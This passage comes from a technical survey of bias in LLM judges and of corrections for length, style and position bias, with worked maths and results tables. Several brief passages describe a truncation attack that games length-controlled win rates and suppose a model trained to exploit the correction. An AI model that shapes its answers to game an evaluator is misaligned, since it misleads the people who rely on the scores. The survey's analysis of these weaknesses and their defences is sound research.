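The last column refers to an attack that Dubois and colleagues devised against their own method. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, because the judge rightly rejected the fragments. But the regression now had wins at equal length and losses with very short answers, so it attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well if all its answers were as long as the baseline's. The corrected win rate was 25.9%.

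The remedy was a weak penalty on large values of φ (regularisation). With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model's strength first and uses length only to explain what is left over. This reduced the attacker's score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score, and hardly affected honest models. A heavier penalty would weaken the attack further but leave more of the real length bias in place.

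Truncating answers did not beat leaving them intact in this test. With intact answers, every version of GPT-4 in the published ranking scored at least 30% after correction, more than the attack achieved even without regularisation. The attack distorted the length-balanced win rate much more, raising it by 40.8 points, because the few answers left intact could dominate one of its two groups.

### Length and style control on leaderboards

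AlpacaEval's official leaderboard still ranks models by length-controlled win rate, according to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how far rankings depend on the judge. The study checked published AlpacaEval claims with two length adjustments of its own. One kept only prompts where the model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length, and the other used a logistic regression for each model. In at least one comparison, the models' order then depended on both the judge and the adjustment.

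The correction changes little when answers are nearly the same length. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies it to translations and finds corrected win rates within 1 or 2 points of the raw ones. It also notes that the method needs about 400 items per comparison.

LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, used a regression to control for style in human votes. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the effect credited to one feature depends on which others the regression includes. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 15th when LMSYS corrected for length alone, and to 18th when it also corrected for formatting.

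Unlike AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models. This shared coefficient cannot account for length effects that differ between models, but it should be harder to manipulate, because a single model has little influence on a coefficient fitted to all the votes.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the correction. It warned that a positive tone may go along with a better answer. In August 2025 Arena switched its leaderboard for web-search answers back to the uncorrected model because style had different effects there. In May 2026 it added a term for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Such models had been winning more often. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the rankings, lists style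 control as the default view of the text leaderboard in October 2026.

Users of Scale AI's leaderboard also tend to prefer longer answers. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of comparisons, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also tended to prefer the slower answer, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of thoroughness. Controlling for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. But a model that reasons for longer may well answer better. If so, controlling for loading time, like controlling for length, partly penalizes quality.

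### Correcting the reward during training

Many developers train with a reward model, a network that has learned from human preferences to score answers. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, the model being trained writes longer answers.

One early remedy changed the reward model itself. *ODIN* (2024) gave it two outputs, trained one to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with length, and threw away the first before using the second for training. Another remedy applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO has an implicit reward r, which depends on how much more likely an answer has become since training began. For an answer of length L, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, describe two ways to adjust it:

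r − αL (length penalty), or r / L (length normalisation)

The constant α sets the penalty for each extra token. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced this kind of penalty, reports gains of up to 15–20% in length-corrected win rates.

The method most similar to length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects a reward model's finished scores without changing the model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a smooth curve of reward against length for a large set of answers, then subtracts it from the scores. For example, if answers of 1,000 characters score 0.6 higher on average than answers of 500, the method subtracts 0.6 from the lead of any 1,000-character answer over a 500-character one. Because the curve can bend, the method does not have to assume that each extra character changes the score by the same amount.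 Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

Across 33 reward models, this correction raised the average score on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, by 3.11 points. The most biased models gained the most. Models trained on the corrected rewards also achieved higher length-controlled win rates. But the method assumes that true quality does not depend on length across the data set. If longer answers really are better on average, the correction removes that advantage too, because the curve includes it. AlpacaEval's regression makes a weaker assumption because it accounts for model strength and instruction difficulty.

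*SERL* (2025) corrects a reward from an LLM judge. A model compares its own answers, and each win is multiplied by the loser's length divided by the winner's. A winner that is 25% longer than the loser earns 0.8 of a win. Comparisons between answers of very different lengths don't count.

Adding length to the reward can have side effects, however. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, studied a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training encourages those that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it. Suppose three answers earn 0.60, 0.64 and 0.65 for quality, so the average is 0.63. If the first gets a bonus of 0.06 for being short, its reward rises to 0.66 and the average rises to 0.65. Training now encourages the worst answer and discourages the second,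 even though the second's reward has not changed.

Such reversals were common with the graded rewards that open-ended tasks require. When Weng and colleagues applied one existing length adjustment to stored answers, an average of 11.73% switched between encouraged and discouraged. With rewards reduced to pass or fail, only 0.30% did. Their own method first uses quality alone to determine which answers to encourage, then gives extra weight to the shorter ones. This extra weight is smaller when the encouraged answers differ clearly in quality.

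Weng and colleagues produced answers about 30% shorter than those from training on quality alone, while keeping 98.4% to 102.0% of the improvement in quality, compared with 68.3% to 75.5% for two rival methods. GPT-4.1 judged two of the three benchmarks behind these figures, so the figures depend partly on its preferences about length.

### Has anyone trained a model to exploit the correction?

No published experiment appears to have trained a model with the length-controlled win rate as its reward. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* said in 2024 that it was not yet clear whether models could still game this score, and the evidence since then is indirect.

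In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a comparison model's. It scored poorly on AlpacaEval, probably because of the length correction, which may have worked as intended.

Developers use the score to choose between training methods, which is a slower way of optimising for it. Zhao and colleagues selected components of their method partly by AlpacaEval results and raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 51.7%, which puts a small open model level with GPT-4 Turbo. Better answers may explain much of the gain, but so may judge preferences unrelated to length, which this correction does not remove.

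At least one developer has optimised a model for human votes. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena changed its policies in response.

A model trained to maximize the corrected score might learn a milder form of the truncation attack, writing at full length where it was likely to beat the baseline and briefly where it was likely to lose. The regression would then attribute many of its losses to brevity and credit it with wins it would not have had. Short but complete answers would also be much harder to detect than answers cut to a few characters.

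## When can a judge's verdicts alone reveal its bias?

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B many times in each order. A is worse than B by 0.4 logits, but the judge adds 0.8 to A for being longer and 0.5 to whichever answer comes first. When A comes first, its logit is −0.4 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9, and it wins 71% of the time. When A comes second, its logit is −0.4 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1, and it wins 47.5% of the time.

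An analyst who sees only those two win rates can convert them back into logits. Half the difference between 0.9 and −0.1 is 0.5, which is the position effect. The mean is 0.4, which is A's lead with the position effect removed. But that lead combines a difference in quality with an effect of length, and many pairs of numbers add up to 0.4:

| Quality of A minus quality of B | Effect of A's extra length | A's lead |
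|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | +0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| +1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

A might be the worse answer with a judge that favors length, or the better answer with a judge that penalizes it. These explanations predict the same win rates, so repeating the comparison can't show which is true.

### More comparisons do not help

Comparing A and B with other answers doesn't settle the matter either, as Xu and colleagues prove. In their verdict formula, each answer has its own quality θ and a fixed value x of the covariate, here its length, and c is the weight the judge gives to length. Choose any number δ, add δx to the quality of every answer, and subtract δ from c. For any two answers, the logit becomes

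(θ₁ + δx₁) − (θ₂ + δx₂) + (c − δ)(x₁ − x₂) + κ = θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + κ

The new qualities add δ(x₁ − x₂) and the new coefficient subtracts the same amount, so every probability stays the same, whichever pairs the judge compares and however often. Statisticians say that c is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. The verdicts do determine the position effect κ and, up to a constant, each answer's apparent quality, θ + cx.

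Counting wins doesn't remove a judge's bias toward long answers. With enough comparisons, an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking orders answers by how good they seem to the judge, so a long answer ranks above any better short answer whose lead in quality is smaller than the length bonus.

Xu and colleagues say that the theorem would not surprise a psychometrician. Economists have a similar problem when they follow the same people over time and give each person a separate term, because that term absorbs the effects of anything about the person that never changes. Xu and colleagues object that people who correct LLM judges report c as if they had measured it.

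They also checked the result on real verdicts. They set c to a series of values within 1 logit of their estimate, refitted everything else each time, and compared how well the formula fitted. Fit is measured in nats, and a difference of 1 nat means that one version makes the observed verdicts about 2.7 times as probable as another. They used 48 sets of verdicts from four judges, ranging from 240 comparisons of 16 texts to 6,320 comparisons of 80 texts. The difference was 0.0000 nats in all 48, so even the largest sets, with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, added no information about c. An earlier version of the test had moved c without refitting the qualities and found a large loss of fit, but that loss was not evidence about c because the qualities could not adjust to compensate.

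### The prior chooses the answer

The fifteen length coefficients reported earlier came from this formula, so something other than the verdicts must have picked out one value for each judge. Xu and colleagues used a prior, a statement made in advance about which values are plausible. Theirs treats qualities and coefficients near zero as the most plausible. Among all the combinations that fit the verdicts equally well, the calculation returns the one that the prior makes most probable:

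ĉ = λN · Cov(φ, x) / (λN · Var(x) + 1/τ²)

Here φ is apparent quality, N is the number of texts, and λ and 1/τ² set the strength of the priors on quality and on c. In the Moon texts, x is 1 for an elaborate text and 0 for a terse one, and about half of the 30 texts are elaborate. With Xu and colleagues' settings, the prior on c shrinks the estimate by only about 1%. The length coefficient is then almost exactly the average apparent quality of the elaborate texts minus that of the terse ones. The correction treats that whole difference as bias, which is right only if the two groups are equally good on average.

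The correction worked on the Moon texts, where the two groups were equally good because Xu and colleagues assigned the elaboration independently of quality. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the share of the five best texts that reached the top five rose from 50% to 82%. The other four cheap, biased judges gained 20 to 27 points, although only Llama and Qwen judged enough sets to allow a significance test.

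In SummEval, people had given longer news summaries higher scores, so the correction subtracted real quality. The share of the best summaries recovered fell from 52% to 43%. The correction also hurt results slightly on Nectar, a collection of answers ranked by GPT-4, where the share of the best answers recovered fell from 58% to 52%.

Xu and colleagues simulated a judge and varied the correlation between quality and length. The benefit of the correction shrank steadily as the correlation rose, and became a loss at 0.22 for a weak bias (c = 0.5) and at 0.60 for a strong one (c = 3). The threshold was higher for the strong bias because removing a large bias can outweigh the loss of some real quality. It also fell to 0.22 with only 15 texts, but the strength of the priors hardly affected it. So there is no single threshold for new tasks, and nobody can calculate the correlation without already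 knowing the quality of the answers. Xu and colleagues propose using a small set of trusted labels to decide whether to apply the correction.

The correction introduces errors even when the judge is unbiased. In the simulation, estimating a coefficient that was really zero reduced the share of top texts recovered from 86% to 79%. Tuning the prior to the verdicts doesn't solve the problem, since each setting is another assumption about how quality and length are related.

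### Why the order effect can be measured

Position is a property of the comparison, so the same answer can come first in one comparison and second in the next. Its length is the same in both.

In *DIAL*, a method that combines many LLM judges with a few human votes, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the exact condition for measuring an order effect. Each comparison is a row in a matrix, with +1 in the column of one answer, −1 in the column of the other and 0 in the remaining answer columns. A further column contains +1 if the answer marked +1 came first and −1 if it came second. With N answers, the verdicts determine both the order effect and the scores (up to a constant) exactly when this matrix has rank N. This requires that the comparisons link all the answers, directly or through others, and that the order column is not a linear combination of the answer columns.

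An equivalent test uses loops of comparisons. Suppose the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, once each. The three logits are θ_A − θ_B + κ, θ_B − θ_C + κ and θ_C − θ_A + κ. The qualities θ cancel in the sum, which leaves 3κ, so the design identifies the order effect κ even though no pair appears in both orders. The shortest such loop is one pair shown in both orders.

Some common designs fail the test. If a developer compares several new models with several old ones and always shows the new model first, adding 1 to the quality of every new model and subtracting 1 from κ leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged. The order effect therefore cannot be separated from quality, just as length could not. AlpacaEval avoids this by randomising the order. Even with a good design, the best-fitting κ is infinite if the judge always chooses the first answer.

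*The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies the half-sum and half-difference to verdicts on a five-step scale, from +2 for "A much better" to −2 for "B much better". The judges compared 500 answers with a fixed reference answer in both orders. On average, DeepSeek favored the reference by 0.52 steps and the answer shown second by 0.33 steps. When both answers were the reference, DeepSeek declared a tie 95.8% of the time, so a test with identical answers would have missed most of its position bias. The calculation assumes that all steps are the same size, and it can be wrong near the ends of the scale, where a verdict already at +2 or −2 can't move further to reflect position bias.

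All of this assumes that first place helps every answer equally, which it may not. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, for example, distinguishes a general order bias from an order effect that depends on whether an answer displays citations. Suppose that A would lead B by 0.4 without any position effect, and that first place adds 0.7 for A but only 0.3 for B. A's logits are then 1.1 when it is shown first and 0.1 when it is shown second. Half their difference is 0.5, the average of the two bonuses, but their mean is 0.6, so averaging over both orders still overstates A's lead by 0.2.

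### Averaging probabilities is not the same as removing the order term

In the opening example, A wins 71.1% of the time in one order and 47.5% in the other, an average of 59.3%. Averaging the logits instead gives 0.4, which corresponds to a win rate of 59.9%. The two methods nearly agree because the position effect is small.

A judge's verdicts alone do not reveal its bias when the position effect is large. In Xu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-chat had a position coefficient of −2.40. If one answer is better by 2 logits, a judge with no position bias picks it 88% of the time. A judge with DeepSeek-chat's bias picks it 99% of the time when it appears second and 40% when it appears first, an average of 69%. Cai and colleagues prove that the probability averaged over both orders always favours the same answer as the true preference but is closer to 50%.

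The shrinkage also differs from pair to pair, which can make the leads used for a ranking inconsistent with one another. Suppose A leads B by 2 logits and B leads C by 2, so A leads C by 4. After the same judge's probabilities are averaged, the first two leads appear to be 0.82 each and the third 2.38. No single set of strengths can produce all three numbers, because 0.82 + 0.82 is only 1.64. Cai and colleagues note that the error may be small in practice, because averaging under a mild position bias is close to rescaling every score.

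Leaving order out of the model is much riskier when one order dominates. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges in both orders. In one test, they used data from five order-sensitive judges with only 5% of the comparisons swapped. A fit that pooled the judges and ignored order became much worse at predicting held-out human votes, while fits with an order term for each judge stayed stable.

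### Judging twice and calling disagreement a tie

Averaging logits for a single pair requires the judge's probabilities or many repeated verdicts. A developer who has only one verdict for each order of the answers can use a rule that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023. It counts a win only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. Li and colleagues note that developers have also widely adopted this rule when using a judge to produce preference data for training.

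In the opening example, a judge that always names the answer it finds more probable picks A when A comes first (0.9) and B when B comes first (−0.1), so the rule records a tie. The rule records a tie whenever the gap in apparent quality is smaller than the position bias. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's coefficient of 1.42, that includes pairs on which the judge would give one answer up to an 81% chance if it had no position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose by position alone on 795 of 1,000 pairs of news summaries, so the rule would have recorded at least 795 ties.

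These ties do no harm to a win rate that counts each tie as half a win, because the result equals the average of the two verdicts. They matter when someone needs a decision on each pair. Soumik tested the rule on five judges in *Judging the Judges*:

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, tie rule | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
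| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The figures are rates of agreement with human labels. MT-Bench's labels include ties, so some of the new ties were correct, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so each tie counts as an error and the rule can hardly raise agreement. The losses are therefore partly due to the scoring, which penalizes a tie as much as a wrong verdict even though a tie is less misleading.

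This rule loses fewer verdicts to ties when the judge is more consistent across the two orders. Also asking Claude Sonnet 4 for scores on several criteria and step-by-step reasoning made it more consistent, which reduced its ties from 32.8% to 12.5%.

Recording a verdict as a tie also loses information. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* distinguishes correct ties between equivalent answers, reasonable ties on pairs where people hesitate too, and ties that erase a difference people can see. The ties in that study came from strict instructions, but disagreement between the verdicts in two orders can also produce all three kinds. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) keeps some of the lost information by recording whether the judge chose the first answer both times or the second both times. Comparing the two rates shows which position the judge favours. When an addition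 to the prompt pushed Qwen towards the second answer, ties from choosing the first fell by 5.9 percentage points and ties from choosing the second rose by 2.9.

Judging each pair in both orders does not remove length bias. On the five cheap, biased judges, Xu and colleagues found that a majority vote over both orders recovered 61% of the top texts, the same as ordinary win counting. Subtracting the length trend from the finished scores recovered 85%, as did the full formula. Both of these methods relied on quality and length being unrelated in those texts.

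### Writing the same content at two lengths

The proof that c is not identified assumes that each answer has its own quality and one fixed length. Xu and colleagues avoid these conditions with a paired rendering design, in which they write the same content twice, once tersely and once with empty elaboration, and assign both versions the same quality.

When the judge compares the two versions of one text, the quality terms cancel. The logit for choosing the first version is c + κ if the elaborate version comes first and −c + κ if the terse one does. Half the difference between these logits is c, and half their sum is κ. Adding δx to the qualities can no longer hide the bias, because the two versions share one quality, which can't rise by δ only for the elaborate one.

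The 48 sets of verdicts described above contained such pairs. Xu and colleagues analysed each set twice, first with a separate quality for every version and then with a shared one. The table gives the difference in fit across the values of c they tried.

| Contents, each written twice | Separate qualities | Shared qualities |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
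| 25 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

A difference of 172.7 nats means that the worst-fitting value of c makes the verdicts about 10⁷⁵ times less probable than the best one. A strong prior on quality still pulls c towards zero. With 40 contents, the estimate differed from the one without a prior by 0.09 under a weak prior and by 0.66 under a strong one. This is ordinary shrinkage, which fades as data accumulate. With separate qualities, no estimate exists without a prior.

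Both analyses use the same verdicts, so all the extra information comes from the assumption that the two versions are equally good. The Moon texts are equally good by definition, because elaboration does not count towards their quality. Someone who thinks elaboration helps readers would reject this assumption and see part of c as good judgement. Soumik's comparisons of plain prose with Markdown depend on the same kind of assumption, so it mattered that his two human readers preferred Markdown only slightly.

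The design also requires control over the texts. A leaderboard would have to rewrite each model's answers at a second length without changing their content, and the resulting c would apply only to that style of rewriting. GPT-4o-mini rewarded authoritative-sounding elaboration and penalised obvious filler, so a c measured with one would be a poor estimate of c for the other.

### What length-controlled win rates assume

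The regression in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* does estimate a length coefficient from verdicts alone, because it gives each model one strength for all 805 instructions, with an adjustment for each instruction's difficulty. The same strength is then observed with responses of many different lengths, much as one quality is observed with two lengths in the paired design.

By contrast, a model's 805 answers vary in content as well as length. The regression assumes that, after adjusting for difficulty, the length of a model's answers is unrelated to their quality. But if a model writes more when it knows more, its longer answers will tend to be better. Because the regression gives each model only one strength, it counts that extra quality as length bias. The fit still returns a precise-looking coefficient, and adding more instructions would make it more precise but no more accurate.

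The truncation attack exploits this assumption by shortening a model's answers exactly where they are bad. The defence is a penalty on large length coefficients, which works like a prior. The penalty roughly halved the attacker's corrected win rate, although the verdicts stayed the same.

### Agreement between judges

When there are no labels or paired texts, another option is to treat the agreement of several judges as the standard. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. A small neural network sets how many points are at stake in each comparison and replaces the judge's all-or-nothing verdict with a fraction. Its inputs describe the two answers and how closely each resembles the answer the judge would write, which is a clue to self-preference. Training pulls each judge's ratings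 towards the average over all judges.

Ten models served as both contestants and judges. On 100 prompts that the network had not seen in training, UDA reduced the spread between the judges' ratings by 63% and raised their average correlation with human scores from 0.65 to 0.81. However, the plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings had a correlation of 0.89, higher than the corrected judges achieved on average.

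Judges that agreed more were not always more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed the inputs about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more closely, but the correlation with human scores fell to 0.51, below its starting value.

The theorem on length bias extends to a panel. If all the judges respond to the same underlying quality, adding δx to every quality and subtracting δ from every judge's length coefficient leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The verdicts can therefore show how much more one judge favours length than another, but not how much the judges favour it on average. Using the consensus as the standard means assuming this average is zero.

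That is plausible for self-preference, because each judge favours a different contestant and some judges underrate themselves. It is much less plausible for length. The five cheap judges in Xu and colleagues' tests had length coefficients between 0.98 and 1.78, and moving them all to their average would leave each with a bias of about 1.3. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of their method, that moving judges towards the average never increases their total bias. But when all the judges lean the same way, the total does not fall. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share. All five of Soumik's judges leaned towards Markdown, four of them strongly, so their consensus would have favoured it too.

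## How can a judge's output probabilities be corrected?

A judge's slight bias towards "A" can decide a verdict given with 51% probability, but not one given with 99%. A developer who can see these probabilities can estimate the bias and subtract it, often with only one call per pair.

The probabilities come from the point in the output where the verdict should appear. Several tokens can express the same verdict, such as "Yes" and "yes", so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the token probabilities for each verdict and rescales the totals to sum to 1.

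The methods below remove a constant bias towards a label, a position or a score. They do not correct length bias, because it varies from pair to pair with the lengths of the answers.

### Measuring the leaning with an empty input

The basic method is older than LLM judges. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, had GPT-3 classify texts, for example film reviews as positive or negative, after showing it a few solved examples. Reordering the same examples could move the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54% to 93%. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the examples, came near the end of the prompt, or were common words in its training data. With one prompt, it labelled far too many reviews positive when the threshold for "positive" was a probability of 50%. Raising the threshold to 68% made it right 94% of the time, so its probabilities already separated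 positive reviews from negative ones.

Contextual calibration finds a better threshold without labelled data. The developer keeps the prompt, replaces the text to be classified with "N/A", and reads the probability of each label. "N/A" is neither positive nor negative, so an unbiased model would give each of those labels 50%. In one example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. For each later input, the developer divides each label's probability by that label's probability for "N/A" and picks the label with the larger result. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three such inputs ("N/A", a blank and a placeholder for a hidden word) and improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

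Suppose an LLM judge gives "A" a probability of 0.65 and "B" 0.35 when both answers are empty, and 0.60 and 0.40 on a real pair. Dividing the real pair's probabilities by the empty pair's gives 0.60/0.65 = 0.923 for "A" and 0.40/0.35 = 1.143 for "B". Rescaled to sum to 1, these are 0.447 and 0.553, so the verdict changes from "A" to "B". In logits, the same correction is 0.41 − 0.62 = −0.21. The 0.62 is an estimate of κ, the position term in the verdict formula, which here includes any label bias.

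"Calibration" here is like zeroing a kitchen scale. Statisticians more often use the word to mean making a model's confidence match how often it is right, which requires human labels.

### Why "N/A" can mislead

An empty input is a poor way to measure a model's bias when the task is to compare two texts. In an example from *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023), a model had to decide whether a sentence answered a question. When both the sentence and the question were replaced with "N/A", the model leaned towards "yes", apparently because the two texts matched. Contextual calibration treated this as a general bias, and correcting for it skewed the other verdicts.

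Pairwise judges can have the same problem. Two empty answers are identical, and several of the judges discussed earlier called identical answers a tie but showed a clear order bias on real pairs. Testing such a judge on empty answers would show no bias to correct.

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that "N/A" was not neutral even for single texts. It pushed one model towards "positive" on sentiment tasks. Their alternative, domain-context calibration, draws random words from the texts under test, joins them into strings of those texts' average length, and averages the model's probabilities over 20 such strings. In a test on a collection of tweets, GPT-J had no preference between "neutral" and "hate" when it read random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 95% when the random words came from the tweets.

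On three sets of tweets, with no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J's macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 100 that gives every label equal weight) was 56.0 without correction, 30.9 with contextual calibration and 65.9 with domain-context calibration. But random words do not solve the problem with comparisons. Zhou, Wan and colleagues found that they also gave a misleading estimate on the question-and-sentence task, perhaps because the model detected chance relations between the two strings.

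Batch calibration, Zhou, Wan and colleagues' own method, averages the model's probabilities over a batch of real items, not artificial inputs, and subtracts that average from each item's probabilities. Suppose a judge chooses between two verdicts whose probabilities sum to 1, and gives "A" 60% on average. After the correction, "A" wins only if its original probability is above 60%. Dividing by the average would give the same threshold. The method needs no extra model calls, and it had the best average accuracy of the calibration methods tested on 13 classification tasks with Google's PaLM 2 models.

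For a judge, this correction assumes that "A" and "B" deserve to win equally often. Randomly ordering the answers makes that roughly true. But if a developer always puts a new model's answers first and those answers are better 70% of the time, the average includes that advantage, and the correction removes it. For scores, assuming that every score is deserved equally often is harder to justify, since most answers from a good model may deserve a 4 or a 5.

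Averaging over real items is most useful when a model gives nearly the same answer to everything. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) recommends looking at a histogram of such a model's predictions before concluding that it lacks an ability. A correction fitted on a small set of unlabelled items can show whether the model has the ability.

*Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024), the largest independent test of the first two methods, ran ten models on 279 classification tasks. Contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and it made label bias considerably worse in models trained to follow instructions, as nearly all LLM judges are. Domain-context calibration often helped, but usually not for those models when the prompt contained eight or more solved examples.

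### PriDe: estimating the leaning from swapped options

A developer can also measure the bias by showing the same options in different orders. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) developed this idea for exam questions with options A to D in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. On 1,000 questions where each letter was correct a quarter of the time, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its accuracy on the full test was 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D.

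Their method, PriDe, assumes that the model's probability for a label is proportional to a product:

P(label) ∝ prior(label) × belief(the answer under that label)

The prior is the leaning towards the label, and the belief is what the model makes of the content. Suppose the developer rotates the options until every answer has appeared once under every label. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Averaged over the rotations, the belief part is the same for every label, because each label has carried every answer once. Any remaining difference between the labels must come from the prior:

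prior(label) ∝ exp( average over rotations of log P(label) )

With two options, this is the same calculation the previous section used to identify the order effect. In that section's opening example, the logit for the first answer was 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. The average, 0.5, corresponds to a prior of 62% for the first label. If the judge then gives "A" 60% on a new pair, subtracting 0.5 from the logit reduces this to 48%, and "B" wins.

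PriDe needs fewer calls because it applies the average prior to items given to the model in only one order. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues typically rotated 5% of the questions. For a judge with 1,000 pairs, that means running 50 pairs in both orders and 950 in one, which takes 1,050 calls instead of 2,000. Across 20 models, PriDe reduced the imbalance between labels more than full rotation did with a similarly small amount of compute. The answers it changed were mostly low-confidence ones.

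PriDe works without distinguishing label bias from position bias, since the prior contains both. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects by removing the option letters and having the models choose between the contents of the options. This reduced the imbalance in most models, so they concluded that the letters mattered more. The remaining position bias varied irregularly between models and tasks.

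### CalibraEval: fitting a curve

PriDe moves every logit by the same amount. Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, argue that the real relation between leaning and belief may be more complicated, and fit a flexible curve g that turns the judge's probability for "A" into a corrected one. The fit uses three versions of each pair:

| Version | Shown first | Shown second | Probability of "A" |
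|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A: answer 1 | B: answer 2 | s₀ |
| Places swapped, labels kept | B: answer 2 | A: answer 1 | s₁ |
| Answers under each other's labels | A: answer 2 | B: answer 1 | s₂ |

An unbiased judge would give "A" the same probability in the first two versions, since "A" is answer 1 in both. In the third, "A" is answer 2, so its probability should be 1 minus the original. CalibraEval chooses the curve that makes this sum as small as possible over all the pairs:

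( g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1 )² + ( g(s₀) − g(s₁) )² − λ( g(s₀) − g(s₂) )²

The first two terms penalise violations of the two conditions. A curve that returns 0.5 for everything would satisfy both conditions, because a judge that never prefers either answer is consistent, but it would be useless. The third term prevents this by rewarding a difference between g(s₀) and g(s₂). With λ = 0.5, which Li, Chu and colleagues used, a constant 0.5 scores 0, while corrected values of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 score −0.5 × 0.6² = −0.18 (lower is better). Values of 1, 1 and 0 would score better still, whether or not the verdict was right, so the corrected probabilities do not measure how likely the judge is to be right.

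The curve must also preserve order, meaning that a higher original probability never becomes a lower corrected one. Li, Chu and colleagues sort all the observed probabilities and build the curve as a staircase in which every step goes up. The fit adjusts only the heights of the steps.

Because the curve always rises, it crosses 0.5 at a single point, and "A" wins only above that point. For a choice between two answers, the curve therefore acts as a single threshold, as do contextual calibration and PriDe, and the methods differ only in where they put it. The rest of the curve matters if someone averages the probabilities into a win rate.

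Li, Chu and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of pairs. The table shows how consistent the verdicts were on average when labels and positions changed. Consistency is measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.3 | 33.2 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
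| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 26.6 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 11.1 | 29.9 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 72.7 | 68.4 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.7 | 36.5 | 33.3 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 75.4 | 72.1 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

Contextual calibration made all six judges less consistent on average, which fits the objection to using "N/A" in comparisons. CalibraEval gave every judge its highest average consistency, but the judges that were inconsistent to begin with remained so, and GPT-4o gained only 0.4.

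This comparison somewhat favours CalibraEval, because the table measures consistency on the same pairs used to fit CalibraEval's curve for consistency. Accuracy, meaning agreement with the correct or human verdict, is a more independent check. For Llama-3-8B, Qwen-14B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, CalibraEval raised accuracy by 0.3 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the judge and the test. PriDe's effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 3.6.

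Both conditions in the objective contributed to the improvement. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on the RewardBench test set, kappa rose from 20.1 to 26.8 with only the condition on labels, to 27.4 with only the condition on places, and to 32.0 with both.

### Asking the judge for random numbers

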